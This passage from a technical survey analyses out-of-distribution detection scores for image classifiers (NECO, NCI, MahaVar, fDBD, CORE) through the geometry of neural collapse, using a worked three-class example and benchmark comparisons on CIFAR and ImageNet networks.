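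In the three-class example, all weight vectors have length 1, so pScore is the cosine between the feature vector and the predicted class's weight vector. This cosine is the product of two others, each measuring one kind of misfit. The first is NECO's ratio, which measures how far the feature vector rises out of the class plane. The second is the cosine between the feature vector's projection onto that plane and the predicted class's weight vector.

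| Vector | NECO's ratio | Cosine within the plane | pScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, near class 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| b, mostly outside the plane | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| c, midway between classes 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d, very short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.9 accepts a and rejects b and c, whereas NECO's ratio is higher for c than for a. The very short vector d still passes with a perfect score, because a cone contains vectors of any length.

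The example makes pScore look somewhat more effective than it would be with many classes. With three classes, a vector midway between two class means points directly away from the third, and its pScore of 0.5 is the lowest that any vector in the plane can have. With a thousand classes, a vector midway between two class means has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The detector can reject it only if its cones are narrower than 45 degrees, and ordinary ID test images have to fit inside the same cones to be accepted.

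Even so, Abrahao's measurements suggest that real features differ more in this angle than in the one NECO uses.

### Whether longer weights should widen the cone

In a fully collapsed network, the weight vectors have equal lengths, so multiplying by ‖w_c‖ would not change how inputs are ranked. The factor can therefore help only if the weight vectors deviate from the simplex frame. Liu and Qin found that it helped on all five OOD datasets, raising the average AUROC from 83.3% to 84.4%. They infer that ID features are less tightly packed in classes with longer weight vectors, and note that these classes tend to have larger decision regions.

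The factor also carries a risk. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that an OOD input becomes harder to detect if the classifier assigns it to a class with a long weight vector or a large bias. It proposes the plain cosine with a class mean instead, and takes the largest value over all classes:

score = max over k of cos(μ_k, h)

In its experiments, class means worked better than weight vectors. The results do not conflict directly, because Liu and Qin compared pScore only with a cosine to the weight vector, and this score uses raw features and raw class means instead of centred ones.

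### Alignment as a logit without length

pScore is closely related to the logit of the predicted class, which is w_c · (h − μ_G) plus a constant for each class, k_c = w_c · μ_G + b_c. Subtracting the constant and dividing by the length of the centred feature gives

pScore = (z_c − k_c) / ‖h − μ_G‖

A detector can compute the constants once. For each new image, it then needs only one length and the largest logit, which the classifier produces anyway. Liu and Qin measured practically the same running time as for softmax confidence.

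Under full collapse, k_c is zero and pScore equals MaxLogit divided by the length of the centred feature. In an ordinary network, the constants can affect pScore because the classifier chooses the class from the complete logits. If class 2 in the example had a bias of 0.3, its logit for b would be 0.29, against 0.20 for class 1. The classifier would then assign b to class 2, and b's pScore would fall from 0.22 to −0.01.

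Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already split the logit in this way to find out which part accounts for its detection performance. They left out the biases and treated the weight vectors as equally long, so that MaxLogit became the largest cosine times the length of the feature. They then scored inputs with each factor separately, using a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Over six OOD datasets, the cosine had an average AUROC of 81.8% and the length 56.9%. MaxLogit, which multiplies the two, had 81.0%, slightly worse than the cosine alone.

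Length was a poor detector there even though the average length was smaller for OOD images than for ID test images throughout training, so the two groups must have overlapped heavily. Its detection score also varied with the training loss. The score fell to 43.9%, below chance, with focal loss, which gives hard images more weight, and rose to 64.9% with center loss, which pulls features toward their class means. The cosine's score stayed between 79% and 82% for all three losses.

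### The norm term

NCI adds the L1 norm of the feature, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, with a weight α:

NCI = pScore + α ‖h‖₁

The premise is that OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin than ID features. The added term, which Liu and Qin call a filter, raises the score of long features but removes nothing by itself. Good alignment can therefore make up for a short length, and a long length can make up for poor alignment.

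In the example, the L1 norms are 1.2 for a and b, 0.68 for c and 0.05 for d. With α = 0.1, NCI is 1.09 for a, 0.34 for b, 0.57 for c and just over 1 for d. The short vector, d, now ranks only slightly below a, and it would still rank above a for any α below 0.026.

A larger α separates d better but also gives high scores to long, misaligned features. If b were ten times as long, its pScore would still be 0.22, but with α = 0.1 its NCI score would be 1.42, higher than a's. This can matter in practice because *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that OOD features can also be long. MaxLogit has the same weakness, but pScore used by itself does not.

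Zhang and Xiang had also replaced the product of cosine and length with a weighted sum. Their score is λ times the largest cosine plus the length, with each first divided by its total over ID data. It reached 82.3% on CIFAR-100, half a point more than the cosine alone, and 87.3% on ImageNet, compared with 86.6% for MaxLogit. NCI differs by centring the feature, keeping the length of the weight vector, and using the L1 norm instead of the Euclidean (L2) norm.

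### Choosing α

No value of α suits every network, and even two classifiers with identical outputs can require very different values. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing all weight vectors by 10 leaves every logit unchanged, but it makes pScore ten times smaller and the norm term ten times larger. Preserving the ranking then requires dividing α by 100.

Liu and Qin tried four values from 0.0001 to 0.1, each ten times the last, and chose between them by testing detection on images of Gaussian noise. They used 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.001 for the ImageNet networks. Tuning on noise requires no real OOD data, so it avoids tuning on the test set. But noise looks very different from a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, and the best balance between angle and length could differ between the two. Zhang and Xiang set λ with Gaussian noise in the same way. In their independent benchmark,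 Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned detectors without even artificial OOD data, using held-out ID images to measure how well a score ranks correct predictions above errors.

For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average AUROC stayed between 88.2% and 88.6% as α moved from 0.0006 to 0.0014. This shows that α doesn't need precise tuning, but the range covers little more than a factor of two, so it doesn't show that the choice among the four values makes little difference. The average AUROC is 84.4% when α = 0, which leaves only pScore, and 78.9% when α is very large, which leaves only the L1 norm.

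An independent implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nci*, sets α to zero by default. Unless the user changes α, the detector named NCI computes only pScore.

### What each part contributes on ImageNet

Liu and Qin tested the parts separately on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Two of the OOD datasets are near-OOD: SSB-hard, which has photographs from related classes in ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, whose creators checked the images by hand to exclude ID objects. The table gives AUROC in percent.

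| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to scaled weight vector | 54.69 | 70.20 | 85.78 | 87.07 | 78.46 | 75.24 |
| Cosine | 65.82 | 79.92 | 90.43 | 91.36 | 89.00 | 83.31 |
| pScore | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 90.51 | 84.41 |
| L1 norm alone | 68.80 | 68.28 | 90.86 | 88.16 | 78.47 | 78.91 |
| NCI | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 | 96.63 | 92.98 | 88.56 |

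The last average is the one that Liu and Qin report, although the five values in its row average 88.78.

The distance score takes the theorem most literally. It estimates λ_c from the training data and measures how far the centred feature lies from the point where the theorem places it:

distance score = −‖(h − μ_G) − λ_c w_c‖

This score works best in the three-class example. The distances are 0.24 for a, 1.21 for b, 0.87 for c and 0.95 for d, so it separates a from the three misfits without a norm term or an α to tune. But it did worst on ImageNet, and was barely better than chance on SSB-hard.

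Liu and Qin attribute this to λ_c, which is hard to estimate when training stops before convergence. Another likely cause is that the distance score counts extra length as a misfit. A feature exactly along m1 but twice as long has a distance of 1, worse than that of d. Zhang and Xiang suggest that a classifier with an ordinary linear last layer can lower its loss by lengthening the features of images it already classifies easily. Unusually long features would then often belong to clear ID images, and the distance score would penalise these images while NCI would reward them.

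Alignment contributes more than the norm on average. Adding pScore to the L1 norm raises the average by nearly 10 points, while adding the norm to pScore raises it by about 4. On SSB-hard, however, the hardest dataset in the table, the L1 norm alone beats pScore alone by two points, and adding the norm to pScore brings its largest gain, seven points. On average, pScore alone is level with the energy score, which reached 84.0% on the same data without using the frame.

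The norm term also helps scores other than pScore. When Liu and Qin added it to a nearest-neighbour detector, the average rose from 82.4% to 85.4%. (They print 86.4%, but their five individual results average 85.4%.) The norm therefore adds information that clustering scores in general lack, and its usefulness does not depend on alignment with the weight vectors.

### Results on other networks

On CIFAR-10, the performance came from alignment, and adding the norm term made almost no difference. For a ResNet-18 tested on six OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 90.47% without the norm term and 90.46% with it, and no single dataset changed by more than 0.01 points.

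Liu and Qin say this happens because CIFAR-10 features cluster more tightly, which leaves less for a second term to correct, and because the L1 norm fails to identify the CIFAR-10 network's OOD features. They add that the procedure for choosing α can then reduce the norm term to almost nothing. The α they report for CIFAR-10 is ten times the ImageNet value, but α depends on the scale of features and weights, so a larger α does not imply that the norm term has more influence.

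Two vision transformers trained on ImageNet fall between these cases. The norm term raised the average from 93.3% to 93.6% for a ViT-B/16, and from 78.9% to 81.0% for a SwinV2. A small gain is plausible for the ViT because its normalisation step gives all features roughly the same Euclidean length, so the L1 norm can vary only with how evenly that length is spread over the entries.

### Do both terms follow from the frame?

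Liu and Qin argue that the norm term, like the alignment term, follows from the geometry of neural collapse. ID features gather around the weight vectors and must also move away from the origin to form a widely spaced frame, while nothing makes OOD features do either. They also argue that a detector can benefit from this geometry long before the frame is complete, because clustering appears as a "precursor" to collapse. NCI worked on both the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and the ImageNet ResNet-50, although neither had fully collapsed.

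The results support the claim that full collapse is unnecessary, but they also weaken the case that the detector works because of the frame. A linear last layer gives a training image a large logit for its class when the image's feature vector points along the weight vector of that class, so training encourages alignment whether or not a frame forms.

One finding runs against the theorem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a model that predicts which detectors will be competitive on a network from measurements of its neural collapse. The model associated competitive performance by NCI with networks whose class means differ from the classifier's weight vectors, which violates NC3, one of the theorem's two assumptions. It associated competitive performance by a cosine score based on class means with tight clusters and close agreement between means and weights. These are correlations across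 small image classifiers, and do not show that poor agreement improves NCI.

The argument for the norm term has a larger gap, because a simplex frame requires the centred class means to have equal length but does not determine that length. If every centred class mean shrank to a tenth of its length, the means would still form a perfect simplex frame. The length depends on the loss and on weight decay.

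The frame also concerns distance from the global mean, whereas NCI measures the L1 norm of the uncentred feature. In a ResNet the features have no negative entries, so the L1 norm is simply the sum of the entries. Sums average in a straightforward way, which means that the L1 norms of the class means average exactly to the L1 norm of the global mean:

(‖μ_1‖₁ + … + ‖μ_C‖₁) / C = ‖μ_G‖₁

An OOD feature at the centre of the frame would therefore have the same L1 norm as an average class mean, so the norm term could not flag it, even though the feature has not "expanded" into the frame at all.

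This can go wrong in the three-class example with its global mean at (2, 2, 2). The short vector d moves to (2.05, 2, 2), with an L1 norm of 6.05. The mean of class 3 moves to (1.5, 1.13, 2), with an L1 norm of 4.63. Both have a pScore of 1, so for every positive α, NCI ranks d above an input exactly at the mean of class 3, even though d is close to the global mean.

The Euclidean length fits the argument better than the L1 norm. In a simplex frame with class means at distance L from the centre, the squared lengths of the raw class means average ‖μ_G‖² + L², so ID features lie farther from the origin than the centre does. But when Liu and Qin used this length in place of the L1 norm on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average AUROC rose only from 84.4% to 85.8%, even with the best of their four α values. Most of the norm term's benefit on that network therefore comes from OOD images producing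 less total activation in the last feature layer, which the frame does not predict.

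## Scores from distances to all classes and from the residual

NECO compares a feature vector with one subspace, and NCI compares it with one weight vector. Some later detectors use more of the geometry. MahaVar and fDBD compare the vector with every class, and CORE scores what remains of the vector after removing its component along the predicted class's weight vector.

### Distances from a class mean and from the centre

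In a simplex frame, all class means are equally far from one another. A feature at one class mean therefore has a distance of zero to that class and the same large distance to every other class, while a feature at the centre is equally far from all of them. In the three-class example, the squared distances to m1, m2 and m3 are

from m1: 0, 3, 3 (average 2, variance 2)

from the origin: 1, 1, 1 (average 1, variance 0)

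A high variance across classes therefore looks like a sign of a familiar input. To see what it measures, let h be a centred feature and L the length of the centred class means. Then

‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² + L² − 2 h · m_c

Only the last term differs between classes, and it averages to zero because the class means sum to zero. The variance is therefore four times the average of (h · m_c)². In a simplex frame, this gives

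variance = 4L² ‖Ph‖² / (C − 1)

where P projects onto the class-mean subspace. The variance is zero only if Ph is zero, so a feature is equally far from all class means exactly when it is orthogonal to the frame. The idea that OOD inputs are equally far from every class is thus the orthogonality claim again, applied to individual inputs. Abrahao's measurements on a ResNet-18 count against both versions.

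If the detector first scales every centred feature to length 1, ‖Ph‖² becomes the square of NECO's ratio. The table shows the result for the four example vectors.

| Vector | Squared distances to m1, m2, m3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| a, near class 1 | 0.06, 2.78, 3.16 | 1.91 |
| b, mostly outside the plane | 1.57, 2.03, 2.40 | 0.12 |
| c, midway between classes 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| d, very short | 0, 3, 3 | 2 |

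Like NECO's ratio, the variance flags b but ranks c above a. Two of c's distances are small and one is large, which reverses the pattern at a class mean but gives the same variance. Scaling also makes d, which started near the centre, look like a perfect member of class 1.

### How MahaVar uses the pattern

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, sorted each image's distances to all classes. For ID images, the nearest class was much closer than the rest, whose distances soon levelled off. For OOD images, the minimum was less sharp. Their detector combines the nearest distance with the variance:

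1. Scale the raw feature to length 1: ĥ = h / ‖h‖.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, d_c = (ĥ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (ĥ − μ_c).
3. Score the input by −(smallest d_c) + α × (variance of d_c over the classes).

The class means μ_c and the within-class covariance Σ_W come from training features scaled in the same way. Multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which images of the same class vary little. With α = 0, the score is the same as that of Mahalanobis++, an earlier detector.

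The nearest distance compensates for the variance's failure to detect c. With the ordinary squared distances from the table, c would outrank a only if α were above 10.

The theorems behind MahaVar use ordinary distances and centred features. They assume that the class means form an exact simplex frame and that every ID feature, including those of test images, lies within ε of its class mean, where ε is less than half the distance between two class means. They assume nothing about the classifier's weights.

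One theorem guarantees that every ID input has a higher variance than a given OOD input, provided that the OOD feature's inner product with each class mean has an absolute value below

L(L − ε) / √(C − 1)

With L = 1 and ε = 0, the limit is a cosine of 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand. In Abrahao's ten-class network, the largest cosine of each near-OOD image averaged 0.72, so the theorem does not cover a typical near-OOD image there.

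A corollary removes this condition but assumes that ID features lie entirely inside the class-mean subspace. Their variance is then the highest possible, and an OOD input can match it only by lying in the subspace too. Kim and Yoon call the assumption an idealised limit. They checked a weaker version, that the average squared ratio is higher for ID than for OOD inputs. It held in all 22 combinations of network and OOD dataset where the network has at least as many feature dimensions as classes.

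### What the variance adds

The table gives AUROC in percent with ImageNet as the ID data, averaged over five OOD datasets and three networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B).

| Distance | Nearest distance alone | With variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 80.24 | 86.76 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features (MahaVar) | 87.75 | 88.64 |
| Euclidean (L2) | 87.39 | 88.02 |
| L1 | 86.67 | 87.50 |

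The variance alone reached only 59.9%, and on textures it was below chance at 48.3%. It can still improve the combined score by correcting comparisons that the nearest distance gets wrong. But for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, adding it lowered AUROC from 90.2% to 85.2%.

The useful information was spread over many classes. On ResNet-50, using the variance over all 1,000 classes raised AUROC from 87.05% to 88.24%, but when the variance covered only the nearest 100 classes or fewer, tuning set its weight α to zero. Tuning also gave no weight to the gap between the nearest and second-nearest class, so the benefit did not come from detecting inputs that lie between two classes.

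Skewness, which measures asymmetry, could distinguish the two patterns that variance cannot separate. In the example, it is negative at a class mean and positive for c. But when Kim and Yoon added a skewness term, average AUROC rose only from 88.64% to 88.72%. After tuning, the term had a negative weight for the two transformers, as expected from the geometry, but a positive weight for ResNet-50.

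The variance added about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, whose features have enough dimensions for a 1,000-class frame, and 0.3 points on ViT-B, whose features have too few. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks, which also differ in design and training.

Centring the features before scaling them, which follows the theory more closely, lowered MahaVar's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 85.3% and barely changed it on the transformers. Kim and Yoon connect the drop to ResNet-50's non-negative features, which give it a global mean of length 21.5, compared with about 2 for the transformers. Features near the global mean may be part of the reason. Scaling them after centring makes them look like d in the table, whereas scaling the raw features leaves them near the centre.

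Kim and Yoon tuned the weight α on OOD validation images, which they acknowledge are rarely available in deployment. Dividing the variance by the nearest distance removes α. This ratio reached 88.4% on ResNet-50, slightly better than the tuned score, though no theorem covers it.

### Distances to decision boundaries

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, also compare a feature with every class, but they measure how far it would have to move for the classifier to change its prediction. For the predicted class c and another class k, the distance is

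D_k = (z_c − z_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖

This is the distance to the surface on which the two logits are equal. The true distance to class k's region can be larger, because a third class may have the largest logit just beyond that surface. For the nearest boundary the formula is exact. The detector, fDBD, averages D_k over the C − 1 other classes and divides by the distance to the mean training feature:

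fDBD = (average of D_k) / ‖h − μ_G‖

Low scores indicate OOD inputs. Computing the numerator requires only the logits and a stored table of weight distances, so the method adds almost no running time. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the total time was 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without computing the distances, while finding them by iterative optimisation took 992 milliseconds.

Under full collapse, fDBD reduces to a familiar quantity. The logits sum to zero, so the differences z_c − z_k add up to C z_c, and every pair of weight vectors is the same distance apart. Substituting these facts gives

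fDBD = √(C / (2(C − 1))) × cos(w_c, h − μ_G)

This ranks inputs exactly as pScore does. In the three-class example, the constant is 0.87, and the scores are 0.84 for a, 0.19 for b, 0.43 for c and 0.87 for d. In an exact frame, the other classes therefore add nothing, and fDBD can differ from pScore only where the network departs from that frame.

Liu and Qin tested the division on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with four OOD datasets. It raised the mean AUROC of the average boundary distance from 86.5% to 89.3%, although the distance to the training mean was close to chance by itself, at 52%. The largest gain, from 86.8% to 92.1%, was on textures, whose features tended to lie farther from the training mean than ID features did.

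That result also weakens the geometric argument for NCI's norm term, because distance from the global mean did not separate ID from OOD inputs on this network.

Another test kept only the k nearest boundaries, and performance improved as k increased on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is surprising if OOD inputs resemble c, which lies on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 and would get the lowest possible score from the nearest boundary alone. Like the MahaVar ablation, this result suggests that closeness to one competing class is a weaker sign of an OOD input than the overall pattern across classes.

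Liu and Qin also prove that ID features lie farther on average from the nearest boundary than OOD features at the same distance from the global mean. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud around a vertex of a simplex frame and count a point as ID if it is within two standard deviations of a class mean. But in 512 dimensions, a typical point in a cloud is about 23 standard deviations (√512) from the cloud's mean, so the proof's ID region would contain almost none of the ID features.

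### The direction of the residual

CORE splits the raw feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector w_c and a residual r:

r = h − (h · w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c

ViM scores the length of its residual, while CORE scores the direction. It averages the residuals of each class's training images and scales the average to length 1, which gives one direction u_c per class. A new input's membership score is the cosine between its residual and the direction for its predicted class:

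membership = cos(r, u_c)

The full score is the sum of this score and the energy score, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the ID training data.

ID residuals aligned better with these directions than OOD residuals did in all five networks that *CORE* examined. The average cosines differed by 0.267 for ViT-B, 0.325 for Swin-B and 0.048 to 0.086 for the three convolutional networks. The table gives AUROC in percent for each part of the score, averaged over eight OOD datasets per network.

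| Network and ID data | Energy alone | Membership alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |

The combined score beat each of its two parts on every network. About 13 training images per ImageNet class were enough to estimate the directions, and using the full training set improved AUROC by at most 0.8 points. The weighting also had little effect, with average AUROC staying between 84.1% and 84.9% as the energy score's share of the total moved from 30% to 70%. However, adding membership can lower AUROC when the unfamiliar classes closely resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, AUROC fell from 79.2% to 77.4%.

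*CORE* attributes the gain to the orthogonality of the feature's two parts, which should make their failures approximately independent. Orthogonality alone does not guarantee independence, because the energy score uses all the logits, and the logits of the other classes depend on the residual. The correlation between the two scores on ID data ranged from 0.06 for Swin-B to 0.49 for the WideResNet, although the parts are orthogonal in both models.

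The paper also describes the sum as flagging an input when either score is abnormal, but in a sum, a high value of one score can offset a low value of the other. A soft minimum is closer to the stated rule, but it did worse, averaging 83.8% compared with 84.9% for the sum.

### Whether the residual contradicts neural collapse

*CORE* attributes the class-specific directions to incomplete collapse, which leaves structured variation within each class. The algebra points to other causes. For correctly classified training images, the average residual of a class is the residual of its mean, and μ_c = μ_G + m_c, so

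average residual = (part of μ_G orthogonal to w_c) + (part of m_c orthogonal to w_c)

Variation within the class cancels in this average. The second part disappears under NC3, which aligns m_c with w_c, but the first part can remain even after full collapse. If the global mean in the three-class example is (2, 2, 2), the average residual is (0, 2, 2) for class 1 and (2.37, 1.37, 2) for class 2. These two residuals point in different directions, although both come from the same global mean.

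The finding is therefore consistent with NC1. If all images of a class had the same feature, their residuals would also be identical, and each would have a cosine of 1 with the class direction. Real networks have not fully collapsed, so misalignment between class means and weight vectors probably contributes too. Subtracting the global mean before computing the residuals would show how much this misalignment contributes, but none of the ablations does this.

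A large global mean could also explain why the differences were so small in convolutional networks. With the global mean at (2, 2, 2), the membership scores are 0.9997 for a, 0.987 for b, 0.995 for c and 1 for d. With the global mean at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), they are 0.99 for a, 0.87 for b, 0.89 for c and 1 for d. The smaller mean makes the difference between a and b ten times larger, but b and c rank below a in both cases. This may be why membership alone detected OOD inputs slightly better on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B, even though the difference in average cosine was only a third as large on ResNet-50.

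CORE removes only one direction of the class-mean subspace, so its result also does not show that class information lies outside that subspace. In a collapsed 100-class network with 512 feature dimensions, the residual can vary in 511 dimensions, 98 of which belong to the class-mean subspace. For ViT-B on ImageNet, the class means may span the whole feature space, in which case no part of the residual lies outside their subspace.

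Once the features are centred, every class mean lies inside the full subspace by definition, so there can be no class-specific average direction outside it. Any class information there would have to take another form, such as the directions in which the images of each class scatter. A detector could still find other useful information in that space. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues for treating the principal and residual subspaces separately because neural collapse concentrates the features' energy in the principal one. It attributes networks' failure to detect OOD inputs with simple geometric structure to this concentration.

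## Benchmark results against competing detectors

The usual baseline in these comparisons is softmax confidence, the largest softmax probability. Several published averages do not match the individual results they summarise, so the averages below are recalculated from those results where possible. All figures are percentages.

### NECO's original results

Ben Ammar and colleagues compared NECO with about a dozen post-hoc detectors. The table gives averages over five OOD datasets (ImageNet-O, textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places365) for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, with the strongest competing detector in brackets.

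| Network | NECO AUROC | Best rival AUROC | Softmax AUROC | NECO FPR95 | Best rival FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 94.05 | 93.53 (ViM) | 88.26 | 27.51 | 29.46 (ViM) |
| SwinV2 | 80.56 | 81.44 (ReAct) | 78.75 | 59.19 | 66.66 (softmax) |
| DeiT-B | 77.44 | 81.58 (Mahalanobis) | 79.05 | 63.90 | 67.52 (MaxLogit) |
| ResNet-50 | 78.89 | 80.74 (KL matching) | 74.01 | 71.36 | 70.86 (KL matching) |

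ReAct caps unusually large feature entries before computing the energy score. The Mahalanobis detector uses the same nearest-class distance as MahaVar, but on unscaled features. KL matching compares an input's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for a class.

NECO had the lowest FPR95 on all three transformers but the highest AUROC only on the ViT. On DeiT, its AUROC was lower than that of softmax confidence. Tuning d to minimise FPR95 on each test set may partly explain this pattern. The ViT also received larger images than the other two transformers (384 pixels wide instead of 224), which may have contributed to its better results.

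On ResNet-50, NECO came third on both metrics, behind KL matching and Mahalanobis, but some of the other detectors scored implausibly low. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the energy score had an AUROC of 51% and ReAct 30%. Liu and Qin report 91% and 96% for the same architecture and OOD dataset, and *CORE* reports almost the same values. NECO's AUROC differed much less, with 88% in its own paper and 92% in Liu and Qin's.

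NECO's large lead over energy-based detectors on this ResNet-50 may be due to how the network was trained. The energy score depends on all 1,000 logits, so it reflects little about the largest one if that logit is only slightly larger than the rest. Some training recipes produce such logits, for example those that replace one-hot class labels with soft ones. MaxLogit, which uses only the largest logit, still reached 80% on iNaturalist in the NECO paper. NECO's lead is therefore unlikely to be as large on other versions of ResNet-50.

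On the CIFAR sets, Ben Ammar and colleagues used two OOD datasets, SVHN and the other CIFAR set. NECO had the highest average AUROC for both networks and both ID datasets:

- With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it reached 99.4% on a ViT and 91.3% on a ResNet-18. Softmax reached 99.0% and 88.6%.
- With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it reached 95.9% on the ViT (the paper prints 95.41%) and 79.4% on the ResNet-18. Softmax reached 91.7% and 76.3%.

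NECO led NuSA, its closest competitor on the ResNet-18, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 points on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 lead as at least 1.28 points, but that is the lead over ViM.

NECO led the CIFAR-100 average on the ResNet-18 because it did much better than softmax confidence on SVHN, with an AUROC of 88.57% against 77.30%. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, NECO's AUROC was 70.26%, well below the 75.35% of softmax confidence.

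### NECO and NCI on the same networks

Liu and Qin ran NECO and NCI on the OpenOOD benchmark. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the OOD data were CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, textures and Places365. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they were SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O. The table shows average AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mean of the two |
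|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 92.19 | 82.55 | 87.37 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 84.44 | 88.16 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 88.78 | 89.62 |
| NECO | 90.03 | 85.92 | 87.98 |
| Energy | 90.00 | 84.03 | 87.02 |
| Softmax | 89.83 | 81.55 | 85.69 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 87.15 | 88.23 |
| Scale | 86.01 | 90.29 | 88.15 |
| ASH | 77.42 | 88.71 | 83.07 |

KNN uses the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. ASH removes the smaller entries of a feature vector and enlarges the rest before computing the energy score, while Scale enlarges all the entries by a factor that depends on the largest entries' share of the total.

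KNN and ViM beat NCI on CIFAR-10, and Scale beats it on ImageNet. NCI ranks first only in the mean of the two benchmarks. Liu and Qin report that mean as 89.51 because they use an ImageNet average of 88.56. That lower average would also put NCI just behind ASH on ImageNet instead of just ahead.

A detector can get a high mean by doing fairly well on both benchmarks, so the mean is useful to someone who wants one method for many networks. But an operator with a single network benefits only from a detector's performance on that network. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, KNN would have been the better choice by 1.7 points.

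NCI had the highest average AUROC on a second convolutional architecture, DenseNet, with 94.5% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 83.3% for one trained on CIFAR-100. fDBD, which is closely related to pScore, came second in both cases, with 94.3% and 82.6%. NECO reached 92.1% and 77.2%, and softmax 90.0% and 73.1%.

In these tests, NECO performed almost the same as the energy score, which does not use the frame. On the DenseNets, the two differed by less than 0.8 points on every OOD dataset and by less than 0.3 on most. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, their averages differed by 0.03 points. NECO's projection appears to have helped only on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where NECO scored 1.9 points higher than the energy score.

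This similarity could come from the choice of d, which Liu and Qin do not report. Their score is the product of the ratio and MaxLogit, and it approaches MaxLogit as d grows. A smaller d might have given the geometry more influence on the score, but that would not necessarily have improved the results.

### Why NECO's CIFAR-10 results differ between the papers

Both papers tested NECO on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data, but they report very different FPR95 values. Each cell in the table lists Ben Ammar and colleagues' result first and Liu and Qin's second.

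| Detector | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | SVHN, AUROC | SVHN, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NECO | 86.61 / 85.50 | 57.81 / 72.63 | 95.92 / 92.24 | 20.43 / 30.16 |
| Energy | 85.46 / 86.36 | 58.68 / 66.60 | 93.96 / 91.79 | 29.71 / 35.12 |
| Softmax | 85.07 / 87.19 | 67.41 / 53.08 | 92.14 / 91.46 | 46.77 / 25.82 |

In the first paper NECO has a much lower FPR95 than softmax confidence, and in the second a higher one. Three differences in the set-up could contribute:

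- **The checkpoint.** Ben Ammar and colleagues trained their own network for 200 epochs, to an accuracy of 95.46%. Liu and Qin used one supplied by OpenOOD, with 95.06%. Networks with similar accuracy can still arrange their features differently.
- **The test images.** Ben Ammar and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and Liu and Qin used OpenOOD's split. Leaving out some images at random should change FPR95 by only a point or so.
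- **The choice of d.** Ben Ammar and colleagues tuned it separately for each OOD dataset, and Liu and Qin do not give theirs.

A difference in how the two papers define FPR95 is more likely than any of these to explain why softmax confidence improved by 14 and 21 points while the energy score got worse. Liu and Qin took most of their baseline results from OpenOOD v1.5, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs rather than to accept 95% of ID inputs.

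A third paper, by Kim and Yoon, provides a check on this. They also used OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the same six OOD datasets, but they describe setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs.

| Detector | AUROC, Liu and Qin | AUROC, Kim and Yoon | FPR95, Liu and Qin | FPR95, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.8 | 89.9 | 37.2 | 51.3 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 90.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
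| KNN | 92.2 | 91.8 | 27.5 | 45.7 |
| NCI | 90.5 | 90.4 | 36.3 | 49.9 |
| Scale | 86.0 | 86.6 | 70.7 | 43.6 |

The AUROC values agree to within 0.6 points, but the FPR95 values differ by 8 to 27 points, and softmax and energy swap ranks. A different definition of FPR95 would have this effect, because AUROC is the same under both definitions. Liu and Qin ran NCI and Scale themselves, and those rows show the same gap, so their NECO result probably uses OpenOOD's definition too.

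If so, 57.81% and 72.63% measure different things, and both could be right. On this kind of network, an operator who needs to accept 95% of familiar images would prefer NECO to softmax confidence, but one who needs to catch 95% of unfamiliar images would prefer softmax confidence, because a few unfamiliar images get very high NECO scores.

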